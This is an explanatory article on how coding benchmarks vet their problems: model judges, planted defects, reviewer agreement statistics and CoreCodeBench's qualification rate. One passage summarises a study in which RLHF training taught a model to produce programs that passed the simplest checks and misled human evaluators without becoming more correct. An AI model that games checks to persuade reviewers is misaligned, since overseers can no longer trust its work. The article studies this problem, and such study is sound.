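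Newer models do well on narrow questions about code. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected records of models working on software tasks and paired each record with one specific requirement, such as a project rule the model had to follow. A judge model had to decide whether the first model had met the requirement. Two groups of people independently labelled all 843 coding cases, and Peng and colleagues resolved the disagreements.

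The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, calculated for each type of requirement and then averaged across types. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. The human labellers averaged 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model was almost as accurate. A supervisor that passed 89.4% of sound problems and rejected 89.4% of defective ones would leave the pool in the worked example about 93% sound. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

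Reviewing a problem statement could be easier than this, because the records in the coding cases averaged 49,400 tokens (word fragments that models process), far longer than most problem statements. But it could also be harder. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, whereas a supervisor for a coding benchmark has to recognise ambiguity, which is one of its hardest jobs.

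Two common errors among the judges were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement and adding conditions that the requirement did not contain. A supervisor that made the first error would pass a description that covered four of five branches, and one that made the second would demand details that no test depends on.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the benchmark maker uses it. On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues asked six models about four or five coding requirements in one request, and every model became less accurate, often by more than ten points. This is a reason to ask AutoCodeBench's seven questions separately, although the loss may be smaller with shorter material. A majority vote over repeated answers from the same model helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Voting reduces random errors but cannot correct a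 mistake that the model makes every time.

Instructions to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding cases by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that improves one supervisor may make another worse.

### Shared blind spots

A supervisor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the generator. Suppose GPT-4o leaves one requirement out of each of 100 descriptions, and the supervisor notices 80% of omissions chosen at random. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 20 omissions will remain. But GPT-4o probably left out these requirements because they were easy to overlook, and a supervisor with similar training may overlook them for the same reason. It might then notice only 30 of them, leaving 70.

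Benchmarks differ in how closely related their generator and supervisor models are. CoreCodeBench's generator and supervisor come from different companies, while both of AutoCodeBench's come from DeepSeek. *PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) uses a single small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for both jobs in a pipeline that writes database questions, partly for privacy, because a company can run the model on its own computers.

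Chou and colleagues deliberately chose a generator (DeepSeek-V3) and a critic (DeepSeek-R1) from the same developer, so that any favouritism would affect only that developer's models. They then checked the scores for favouritism. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most points from its own filtering, rising from 28.7% to 36.2%. But removing problems that every model fails adds more points to a high score than to a low one, so proportional gains are a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 26%, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o3, 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These figures support Chou and colleagues' view that any favouritism was small, but they do not show whether DeepSeek-R1 overlooks the same faults as DeepSeek-V3.

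Evidence from Peng and colleagues suggests that a supervisor from another company helps, though less than one with fully independent errors would. They found an average overlap of 20.6% between the errors that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 made on coding cases, which they call surprisingly low. If this means shared errors as a share of all errors by either model, two equally accurate models would each make about a third of the other's errors, compared with about 13% if their errors were unrelated. A second judge would then correctly judge about two-thirds of the cases the first got wrong.

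### Calibrating a supervisor with planted defects

The most direct way to measure a supervisor is to give it problems with known faults. A benchmark maker can start with problems that people have confirmed as sound, then copy each one and add a single fault to the copy. For the word-count problem, the sound version would state that equally frequent words go in alphabetical order. Possible copies include:

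| Change | Defect it creates |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence about ties | Missing requirement |
| Replace "alphabetical order" with "order of first appearance" | Statement contradicts the code |
| Add a test for a helper function named `count_words` | Test goes beyond the statement |
| Delete the test that contains tied words | Tests too weak |
| Add "sort by negative count, then by word" | Statement gives away the solution |

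The benchmark maker should run code to confirm that a planted fault works as intended. For example, if the maker deleted the test with tied words, a program that handles ties wrongly should now pass. The supervisor then reviews the originals and the faulty copies in random order, with the same prompt and settings as for real candidates. Its sensitivity is the share of originals it passes, and its specificity is the share of faulty copies it rejects.

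Each type of defect needs a separate detection rate, because an average can hide large differences. If a supervisor catches 95% of contradictions but only 30% of missing requirements, its average rate describes its performance on neither type. Estimating each rate precisely takes a fair number of examples. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 out of 100, it narrows to about 83% to 94%.

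If the supervisor asks for revisions, someone must also check that each rewrite removed the planted fault without damaging anything else. Checking the supervisor's revisions to the unaltered originals also shows how often an unnecessary revision spoils a sound problem.

Planted faults can make a supervisor look better than it is. Deleting a whole sentence may leave an obvious gap, whereas a generator model tends to omit things that are easy to miss. Planted faults are therefore a poor test for blind spots that the supervisor shares with the generator, unless some of them come from the generator's real mistakes. First drafts that human reviewers have found defective would be a good source of these. In a similar test, Claude's verdicts on the 360 Development problems that people inspected for CoreCodeBench could be compared with the human verdicts. But the result would probably understate how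 many faults Claude catches in first drafts, because all of these problems had already been through Claude's reviews and the information gain filter.

### Measuring what a judge adds to other checks

An accurate supervisor may still add little if simpler checks catch the same faults. PIPE-Cypher is a useful case because its model judge comes after a long series of automatic checks. The pipeline writes questions about a database and answers each with a query in the Cypher language. Code first confirms that the query cannot change any data, uses names and relationships that exist in the database, and returns at least one result. The judge then looks for ambiguous questions and for queries that run without errors but answer a different question.

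Ranganath and Raghavendra tested the pipeline with an ablation, removing parts of it to find out what each contributes. Every version except unconstrained generation met its target number of accepted examples in all eight categories of question. This is good evidence that some constraints are necessary. But the number of accepted examples is a poor measure of a judge, because removing the judge makes a target easier to meet even if the extra examples are defective.

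Their human audit is more informative. Of 80 candidates, the judge and the human labels agreed on 80%, and the judge passed no defective examples. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Sound, according to people | Defective, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 40 | 0 |
| Judge rejected | 16 | 24 |

If the 40 rejected candidates had passed all the automatic checks, the judge kept 24 defective examples out of the benchmark but also removed 16 sound ones. It rejected every defective example, but the sample is small. A judge that passes 12% of defective examples would still have about a one in 20 chance of rejecting all 24.

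In the audit, the judge passed 40 of the 56 sound candidates, a sensitivity of 71%, but this figure depends on the sample's mix of passed and rejected candidates. In the full run, duplicates and empty results caused most rejections, so the judge may have rejected relatively few of the candidates it saw. If it passed 900 of 1,000, then at the audit's rates all 900 would be sound, along with 40 of the 100 it rejected. The judge would then have passed 900 of 940 sound candidates, a sensitivity of 96%.

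A benchmark maker can measure the judge's contribution without running the whole pipeline twice. The judge reviews every candidate that has passed the other checks, and people then inspect random samples of those it passed and those it rejected, without knowing its verdicts. Suppose it passes 800 of 1,000 candidates, and people find 90% of the passed sample and 30% of the rejected sample sound. Then about 720 of the 800 passed problems are sound (90%), compared with about 780 of all 1,000 if the judge were not used (78%). The judge raises the share of sound problems by 12 percentage points but discards about 60 sound ones.

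## Scoring readability, accuracy and completeness

In the last check on CoreCodeBench's Development problems, human reviewers with programming experience score each description by comparing it with the code it replaces. The ACL version of the paper includes the full scoring scheme, so we can work out what flaws a qualifying problem may still have.

### The marking scheme

Reviewers give a description 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three aspects. A 0 means that the description is unusable, with obvious flaws, a 1 means that it has minor flaws, and a 2 means that it has none. A problem qualifies if it earns at least 5 of the 6 points. Fu and colleagues list these criteria:

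| Aspect | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Readability | Software engineers can read the description easily. The sentences are fluent, without typing errors, and as short as clarity allows. The formatting is valid Markdown. |
| Accuracy | The logic matches the original code. The description names the important functions to use, explains the important variables that the code changes, and identifies exceptions correctly. |
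| Completeness | The description covers inputs, outputs, data structures, algorithms, edge cases and every branch. It contains nothing irrelevant or redundant. |

A description that selects the wrong utility function (a helper that the code relies on) gets 0 for accuracy. This is the only fault with a fixed penalty. Reviewers decide for themselves whether any other flaw is minor.

Some faults fit under two aspects, and Fu and colleagues give no rule for scoring them. A reviewer could treat a missing exception as inaccurate exception handling or as an omitted edge case, and could mark down a redundant sentence for readability or for completeness. The problem qualifies if deducting one point leaves a score of 5, but fails if deducting a point under both aspects leaves 4.

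In the July 2025 version, Fu and colleagues name the three aspects but give no scores. They say reviewers marked flawed problems as unqualified. The reviewers probably used the same rule throughout, since both versions report the same qualification rate, although the July wording sounds stricter than a rule that allows one minor flaw.

### What the threshold permits

Only four of the 27 possible score combinations qualify. A problem must get full marks for readability, accuracy and completeness, or lose a single point on one of them. A zero for any aspect leaves at most 4 points, so it always fails the problem. Five is the lowest threshold that guarantees this. With a threshold of 4, a description that was perfectly clear and complete but described the wrong behaviour could qualify.

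Adding up the scores gives the three aspects equal weight, although they affect grades unequally. A typo rarely changes what a model writes, but a small inaccuracy can make the model fail a test, and one failed test is enough for an AC@1 of zero.

Suppose the missing code is the body of `top_words`. Description A reads:

> Count each word in `text`, splitting on whitespace and treating capital and small letters as different. Return a list of the `k` most frequent words, most frequent first, or every distinct word if there are fewer than `k`. Order equally frequent words by Python's default string comparison.

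Description B is the same except for the last sentence, which now reads "Put equally frequent words in alphabetical order." Description C has all the rules in A, but it misspells "splitting" and ends with an extra sentence: "Counting words is a common step in text analysis." A reviewer might score them like this:

| Description | Readability | Accuracy | Completeness | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
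| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Qualifies |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Qualifies |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Fails |

Description B is nearly right, but Python's default comparison puts all capital letters before lowercase ones. For the text "apple Zebra" and a `k` of 1, the original code returns "Zebra", although "apple" comes first alphabetically. If a test includes a tie like this, a model that follows description B will fail it. Only description C fails review, even though it is very unlikely to cause a wrong grade.

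If a description didn't mention ties, the problem would still qualify if the reviewer thought the omission minor enough to score completeness 1 rather than 0. The marking scheme has no instruction to look at the tests, so reviewers might not know whether the omission could affect grades.

Some inaccuracies are harmless. One of CoreCodeBench's published samples describes a method that tracks progress through a required sequence of tokens. According to the description, the attribute `self.completed` becomes true when the whole sequence has matched and "otherwise remains unchanged". But the code also assigns it a value after each successful step that doesn't complete the sequence, and resetting the object makes it false. A model that followed the description would still call the reset method, so its answer would probably pass. A strict reviewer could take off a point for accuracy, and the problem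 would still rightly qualify with a score of 5.

### Whether the tests match the description

Reviewers compare the description with the original code. They don't score whether the tests accept other valid solutions or reject wrong ones, so a problem can earn all 6 points even if its tests are unfair or weak.

Results from *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about resolving issues in mobile apps, show how many problems such a review can miss. Its reviewers scored the problem statement and the test coverage separately, following the example of SWE-bench Verified. Of 541 candidates, they excluded 84 for the statement and 99 for the tests, including 55 that failed on both. That leaves 44 candidates with an acceptable statement but inadequate tests, all of which would have passed a review of the statements alone. (These counts add up to 128 exclusions, but the published total is 134, so one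 of them may be slightly wrong.)

Reviewers can also check the grades that models receive. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers examined 30 tasks and 58 verdicts on agents' solutions, with one engineer per task. They rated 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were false rejections, in which the grader penalised an agent for missing details that the task description had omitted, such as the allowed values of a setting. The sample is small, but this method finds the omissions that change grades. CoreCodeBench's reviewers could similarly read a strong model's failed answers and check whether the description contained what each failed test required.

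### How much detail a description should give

The marking scheme encourages detail and has no penalty for giving away the solution. A description has to cover every branch to get full marks for completeness, but it might lose a point for readability if it is unnecessarily long.

A description can therefore score well by narrating the code line by line. The sample about the sequence of tokens nearly does this. It says to increase `self.fulfilled_idx` by 1, set `stepped = True`, check whether the index equals `self.seqlen - 1`, and so on through both branches. The engineers in *Benchmark Factory* treated excessive detail as a fault, and two of the six tasks they rated poor specified too much of the change.

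Fu and colleagues' comparison of generator models shows how much the style of a description can affect scores. Four models each wrote descriptions, and the same four models then tried to solve the resulting problems:

| Model tested | GPT-4o's descriptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | Qwen-plus-latest's | Doubao-pro-4k's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
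| Doubao-pro-4k | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-plus-latest | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Claude, GPT-4o and Doubao all do worst with Claude's terser descriptions. Claude scores 43 points lower with its own descriptions than with GPT-4o's, and its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 27 points to 5. Fu and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the four models never changes, but their statement that scores "fluctuate slightly" understates these differences.

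Qwen-plus-latest solves almost nothing in this comparison, although it solved more than half of the Development problems in the July version's main results. The papers do not explain the difference or give the number of problems used. If the scores are simple shares of problems solved, the smallest set that could produce all 16 has 38 problems. With 38 problems, Claude would have solved 31 using GPT-4o's descriptions and 15 using its own, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the evidence for a stable ranking would be much weaker, because GPT-4o would have beaten Doubao by a single problem with two of the generators and tied with it on Claude's descriptions.

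The drop has two possible causes. Claude's descriptions may have left out requirements, or the other models' descriptions may have given away more of the solution. The published samples of a retry loop contain some evidence for both. GPT-4o's description names the three parameters to pass when retrying, which a model might need to make the call correctly. It also includes the loop condition as code, while Claude's states only that the loop continues within the maximum number of attempts. Reviewers might give Claude's version 1 point for completeness and full marks for readability and accuracy, so both versions could qualify even though one makes the problem much harder.

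Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the amount of detail more systematically. They had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed prompt for each problem, based on the original prompt and the reference solution, and then made shorter versions. On a set of 60 parallel programming problems, where programs divide work among several processor cores, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 66.7% with the original prompts and 96.7% with the most detailed ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, extra detail made almost no difference.

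Part of the improvement on the parallel problems was built into the method, because Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 detailed prompts when this same model did not pass often enough with the first versions. The prompts still show what kind of detail can help. One original prompt already defined the correct output, the running totals of a list, and gave an example. A 25-word summary of the detailed version adds a method, which is to divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk and adjust the results. A higher score with a longer description therefore does not prove that the shorter one was incomplete.

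Zi and colleagues found that the most helpful details were input and output rules, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns. A complete problem statement needs the rules and edge cases, but a step-by-step breakdown changes what the problem measures. CoreCodeBench's reviewers could score separately whether the description fully specifies the behaviour and whether it prescribes the implementation.

Omissions do not always make a problem harder. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on prompts altered by removing a requirement, making the wording vaguer or adding formatting errors. On HumanEval, for every 100 answers that changed from passing to failing, 40 changed from failing to passing. On LiveCodeBench, whose competition problems have longer statements with explicit constraints and several examples, the figure was 99,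 so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to repetition within the longer statements. If the sentence stating a rule is missing, an example may still show the rule. One of their altered prompts no longer says to put a number between every two neighbouring items in a list, but its example still turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`. Completeness therefore depends on everything the tested model can see. In a Development problem, the model also sees the rest of the file, so a reviewer who looks only at the description and the missing code may penalise the omission of details that the surrounding code provides.

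### Points totals, vetoes and separate rates

Some benchmark makers use a veto, under which one serious fault is enough to reject a problem. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, use this rule for a benchmark that measures how well coding agents follow instructions over several turns of a conversation. Their inspectors reject a set of model-written instructions if it has any of five defects:

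- ambiguity
- contradiction
- requirements that are impossible to meet
- missing information
- a safety, privacy or confidentiality risk

A veto is less strict than it sounds, because the definitions allow for minor flaws. Missing information counts as a defect only if it makes the task impossible to complete, and ambiguity counts only if the possible readings differ substantially or the task is too unclear to infer. The word-count problem without a rule for ties might well pass. The inspector still has to judge how serious a flaw is, but does so when deciding whether it counts as a defect rather than when adding up points.

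Wen and colleagues also have inspectors compare the remaining instructions with the checklists used for grading. They add missing requirements to the checklists, remove invented ones and update any that a later turn has changed. This step checks that the grading matches the task, which CoreCodeBench's scheme does not do. The inspectors correct faulty checklists instead of rejecting the instructions, which makes sense because a checklist item is usually easy to rewrite.

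Candidates for *SkillGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate skills for AI agents, must meet all five of its criteria, one of which requires tests for normal, edge and adversarial cases. Reviewers kept 187 of 678 candidates, or 27.6%.

The choice of rule can greatly change how many of the same descriptions qualify. Suppose each of a description's three aspects independently has a 90% chance of scoring 2 and a 10% chance of scoring 1. If reviewers rejected every description that scored 1 on any aspect, 72.9% would qualify (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Under CoreCodeBench's rule, 97.2% would.

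A veto is best for faults that can cause wrong grades, such as a contradiction or a missing requirement that a test depends on, because good writing cannot make up for them. A points total works better when no single flaw is decisive but several small ones add up, for example when a benchmark maker is choosing which descriptions to rewrite first.

Separate rates for each aspect best show what went wrong. If most rejected descriptions are incomplete, the makers can change the generator's prompt; if most are hard to read, an editing step may be enough. *MobileDev-Bench* publishes separate figures for its statements and tests. Fu and colleagues publish only the combined rate, so readers cannot tell whether the rejected fifth had wrong logic or clumsy sentences, or how many problems qualified with only 5 points.

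For Development problems, a separate minimum for each score would fit the purpose better than a total. Reviewers could require full marks for accuracy and completeness, allow a 1 for readability, and treat redundant sentences as a readability fault. Descriptions A and C would then pass and B would fail. This rule would also reject a description for the harmless mistake about `self.completed`, but the makers could correct that sentence and keep the problem.

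## Choosing, training and checking human reviewers

Reviewers can apply the same marking scheme well or badly, so a qualification rate depends on who they are and how they work. A careful benchmark maker will:

1. Recruit people with the skills that the problems demand.
2. Train them on examples, including borderline cases.
3. Test them on problems with known faults before they start.
4. Give them enough time for each problem.
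5. Have a second person rate a share of the problems without seeing the first verdict.
6. Settle disagreements by going back to the evidence, and keep the original verdicts so that the rate of disagreement is known.

### Recruiting and testing

The skills reviewers need depend on what they compare. CoreCodeBench's reviewers must read unfamiliar Python well enough to notice when a description omits a branch. Some of the benchmark's projects deal with specialist subjects, such as iris recognition and portfolio optimisation. A general programmer can usually tell whether a description matches the code, but may not notice that an expert would read one of its terms differently. In the audit of SciCode, finding the 77 unspecified conventions required scientific knowledge.

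To label their data on model judges, Peng and colleagues recruited several professional teams for each type of task, had them label a pilot set and hired the most accurate team. Each team they hired scored above 90%. They then gave these teams more training, answered questions from the pilot and updated the guideline to prevent errors like those found in it.

A pilot needs enough problems to tell good reviewers from lucky ones. If the pass mark is 90%, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of passing a test of 20 problems, but less than a 1% chance of passing a test of 100. The test also needs plenty of defective problems. If 80% of the problems are sound, someone who approves everything will score 80%, so reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is better. The planted defects used to calibrate a supervisor model would work in this test too.

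Training should settle questions that the marking scheme leaves open. CoreCodeBench's reviewers, for example, had to decide for themselves whether a missing rule about ties was a minor flaw or an obvious one. A few worked examples would make such decisions more consistent.

### CoreCodeBench's reviewers

Three annotators, each with at least a bachelor's degree in a computing subject, reviewed CoreCodeBench's Development problems. Their minimum Python experience was three years according to the main text of the paper's July 2025 version, but two years according to an appendix in that version and the ACL version. Fu and colleagues do not describe any training or entry test.

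The annotators worked full time, for at most eight hours a day, and completed about one task an hour. At that pace, the first review of 360 problems would take three people 15 working days. An hour is long enough to trace how a missing block interacts with the rest of its file.

A second annotator or a member of the author team then cross-checked half of the work, and the reviewers settled any disagreements in meetings. Fu and colleagues report agreement above 95%, but this figure is hard to interpret because they don't say whether the second person could see the first verdict, or whether they measured agreement before or after the meetings. It is also unclear whether agreement meant the same score for each aspect or only the same overall result. Authors are not ideal second reviewers, because they benefit from a high qualification rate and junior annotators may defer to them in a meeting.

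When reviewers disagree about what the code does, running it is better than discussing it. For example, one call to `top_words` will show whether it puts "apple" before "Zebra".

### P2NPCBench's independent ratings

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) kept their reviewers' verdicts independent. Their benchmark, P2NPCBench, pairs problems that have no known fast algorithm with similar problems that do have one. A generator model rewrote the problem statements so that the tested models could not simply recognise them from textbooks. The reviewers checked that the rewriting had not changed the task.

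Three undergraduates each rated the same random sample of 480 rewritten problem statements, without discussing them. They had to give a 0 if the rewrite changed the task or introduced an error, or if they were unsure whether it was faithful. They gave a 1 if it was faithful but close to the original wording, and a 2 if it was faithful and substantially different. The majority vote was 0 for 20 statements (4.2%), which Sayeedi and colleagues removed.

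The raters were in the second-lowest rating band on Codeforces. This may not matter much, because they were told to compare the two versions without solving the problem. But some small changes are easier to spot with expertise. One of the hard problems, about routing several goods through a network, is hard only if the amounts must be whole numbers. A rewrite that left out this condition would make the problem easy, and a rater who didn't know that might overlook the omission.

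Also, removing the 20 statements cleaned up only the sample. If the roughly 1,630 unchecked statements have the same fault rate, about 70 faulty statements remain in the benchmark.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two reviewers who guess will sometimes agree, especially if they both pass most problems. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

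A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two CoreCodeBench reviewers each pass 78.55% of problems. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 61.7% (0.7855 × 0.7855) and both reject 4.6% (0.2145 × 0.2145), so they would agree on 66.3%. An observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663), or about 0.85.

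The same 95% would be less impressive if more of the problems passed:

| Share that each reviewer passes | Chance agreement | Kappa at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 78.55% | 66.3% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |

In the last row, each reviewer rejects 5% of the problems, but each rejects only half of the problems that the other rejects. At CoreCodeBench's pass rate, that share would be about 88%.

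A kappa of 0.85 would be a good result, but the calculation is valid only if the reviewers worked independently. Suppose the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's verdicts, and for 80% of the problems accepted them without checking. If the second reviewer checked the rest and agreed on three-quarters of them, overall agreement would still be 95% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75), but kappa on the checked problems would be only about 0.26.

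Sayeedi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.79. This corresponds to about 90% agreement between any two raters, judging by how often each score won the vote. Although 0.79 is lower than 0.85, it is stronger evidence of consistency because the raters worked separately. They were most consistent in identifying unfaithful statements, the score that mattered most, with a kappa of 0.85.

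In Peng and colleagues' study, hired annotators and an internal team independently labelled 2,458 items and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Both studies gave raters narrow questions and explicit instructions, yet agreement was only about 90%. CoreCodeBench's reviewers had a looser marking scheme, so their agreement above 95% may mean that the second checks were not independent, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

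### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. For example, both might forget that Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones by default, and give full marks to a problem description that puts tied words "in alphabetical order".

Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum error rate. If two reviewers give different verdicts on 5% of problems, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2.5%. It could be much higher, because the calculation doesn't count problems they both got wrong.

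The same limitation affects the 90.5% average accuracy of Peng and colleagues' labellers on coding cases. The final labels came from rechecking only the items on which the two groups disagreed. When both groups made the same mistake, it was counted as correct, so the labellers' true accuracy was probably lower.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to decide whether each model-written program solved a contest problem. The students knew Python, practised on warm-up examples, could run their own tests and earned more for correct verdicts. They were still wrong 31.3% of the time, judged by the problems' full test suites. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the correct answers (0.49).

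Wen and colleagues then trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, which was roughly how the students checked programs. The new programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students' error rate rose to 45.7%. The students were judging a small model's output under time pressure, so the figures don't apply to professionals who have an hour. The mechanism may still matter for benchmarks, because a generator that revises a description until a supervisor model accepts it removes the most visible faults first and leaves human reviewers with the ones that are hardest to see.

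Checking labels a second time does not remove every error either. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) studied how often model reviewers reject correct programs. After an audit of the programs' labels, counterexamples (inputs that make a program fail) exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Reviewers that had to explain and fix faults appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% with corrected labels. Much of the apparent reviewer error was probably error in the answer key. An entry test with a faulty answer key would likewise penalise the most careful candidates, so its makers should confirm the answers by running code wherever they can.

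A benchmark maker can keep measuring reviewers' accuracy during the review by mixing a few problems with known faults into each reviewer's work. If a reviewer misses six of 20 planted faults, they are probably missing similar faults in the ordinary problems. Planted faults can also reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share, which a second opinion from one of them would not.

### Showing reviewers a model's reasoning

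Some benchmark makers, including AutoCodeBench's, give their reviewers a model's comments. This can make reviewing much faster, but it can also anchor the reviewers, so that they stay too close to the first opinion they see.

Assisted review can be fast. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an expert with 14 years of programming experience reviewed 1,962 programs in 14 hours, or about 25 seconds each. The researchers had used language models to damage working programs to a chosen degree, so almost every program had a target score before the review. The expert confirmed or changed the scores after seeing a comparison with the undamaged program, the list of intended changes, the test results, a report from code-analysis tools and a model's comments on quality.

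Much of this saving is legitimate. Tests had already shown whether each program worked, so the expert only had to judge the quality of the code and the size of the repair. The expert also changed 27% of the target scores, which is evidence that they weren't just approving them automatically. Two other experts checked 196 programs, and kappa was 0.967. But if they saw the same reports, the list of intended changes would have led all the experts towards the same score, and agreement would be high even where the target was wrong.

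Anchoring is a greater concern when reviewers are checking the model itself. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with CoreCodeBench, used a model judge to grade the work of coding agents. The judge's verdict differed from that of a conventional test script in 371 cases, and human reviewers sided with the judge in 98.6% of them. Before deciding, the reviewers read the judge's scores and reasoning, along with further analysis by a language model, but from the script they saw only a pass or fail result and some execution logs.

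The judge may well have been right in nearly all of these cases, since test scripts often reject valid solutions. But we can't tell from this result how much was due to the judge's accuracy and how much to its persuasiveness. Guan and colleagues did have reviewers study the issue, the reference solution and the agent's work before reading the judge's reasoning, which should reduce anchoring, but it would have been safer to have them record a provisional verdict at that point. A second researcher's blind check of 48 cases found one error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. It is also unclear whether "blind" meant that the second researcher could not see the judge's reasoning.

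In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how model comments affect human code review. They asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by ChatGPT. In a third condition, they received a review that correctly identified every planted fault, and the researchers told them that it was automatic.

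The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They mostly looked at the parts of the code that the review mentioned, whereas developers working unaided commented on a wider range of places. They found more minor issues with ChatGPT's help, but the number of serious issues they found did not rise. They also did not save time, even when the review they received listed every planted fault, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

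ChatGPT's reviews came from GPT-4, and current models would raise better issues. A better model might not stop reviewers from concentrating on the listed locations, however, because the developers did so even when they were given a complete review. If a benchmark's supervisor model has already reviewed every description, the main purpose of human review is to find what the supervisor missed, and a list of its comments directs people to the places where it already found issues.

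People can also be biased against a model's work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals compared pairs of fixes for security flaws and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers then told them that a person had written one fix and a model the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few openly admitted the bias. A reviewer who knows that GPT-4o wrote a description might mark it more harshly than the same text from a colleague, so it is better not to tell reviewers who wrote what.

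Reviewers can still benefit from a model's comments if they first score the problem alone and record the result. They then read the comments and change the score if the evidence justifies it, and the benchmark maker keeps both scores. If reviewers often change a correct verdict to match a mistaken comment, the comments are doing harm. The benchmark maker could check how often this happens by mixing in a few deliberately wrong comments. This method saves less time than showing the comments at the start, but Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that even showing them at the start may save little time when reviewers check each comment properly.

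## Calculating a qualification rate and its uncertainty

A qualification rate describes only the problems that reviewers inspected. How well it estimates the rate for the remaining problems depends on the sampling method and how often the reviewers were wrong. CoreCodeBench's rate of 78.55% is a good worked example because the paper gives enough detail for readers to check many of the steps.

### What the 78.55% covers

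The figure comes from 360 Development problems that had already passed the information gain filter. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Fu and colleagues say they randomly sampled 30 problems from each project, which gives 360 for 12 projects. In the ACL version, they describe the 360 as 70.5% of the 511 Development problems.

Development problems make up only a third of the benchmark's 1,524 problems, so the reviewers inspected about 24% of them all. The rate does not cover the BugFix or Test-driven problems.

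The 78.55% qualification rate doesn't carry over to the multi-function problems either, since some of these contain several generated descriptions. If each description independently had a 78.55% chance of qualifying, a problem with three of them would have only a 48% chance that all three qualified (0.7855 cubed). Fu and colleagues did check which of the benchmark's 91 hardest problems were built entirely from single-function problems that the reviewers had passed, and found 48 such problems.

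Since the filter kept 48.56% of candidates, about 38% of the candidates that reached it would survive both the filter and human review.

### Checking the arithmetic

No whole number of problems out of 360 gives 78.55%. If 282 qualified, the rate would be 78.33%, and if 283 did, it would be 78.61%. This suggests the rate was not simply a count divided by 360, though the gap is less than one problem and hardly matters for the quality of the benchmark.

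The sample of 30 per project is also hard to reconcile with the published problems. In the July version, Fu and colleagues list each model's Pass@1 by project. On Development problems from open-iris, an iris recognition project, GPT-4o scored 38.46%, which is 5 out of 13. Fourteen of the 16 models scored multiples of one thirteenth, so the project almost certainly had 13 problems. Most of the scores for another project, UniRef, are multiples of one sixteenth.

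The same method gives 47 problems for the portfolio optimisation project skfolio. The ACL version reports the same number in its account of a separate experiment, so the method seems reliable. If open-iris had 13 published problems and UniRef had 16, a limit of 30 per project would allow at most 329 inspections (10 × 30 + 13 + 16). The July tables list langchain's core package, which has 13 problems, separately from the rest of langchain. Counting it as a separate project would raise the maximum to 342, still short of 360.

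Several explanations remain:

- The reviewers may have inspected problems that the makers later left out of the published set. In that case the 360 would not all be among the 511, and the reviewers would have covered less than 70.5% of the published problems.
- Thirty may have been a target or an average, with larger projects making up the shortfall from smaller ones.
- The makers may have calculated a rate for each project and then averaged the rates, perhaps with weights. An average of this kind can fall between 282/360 and 283/360.
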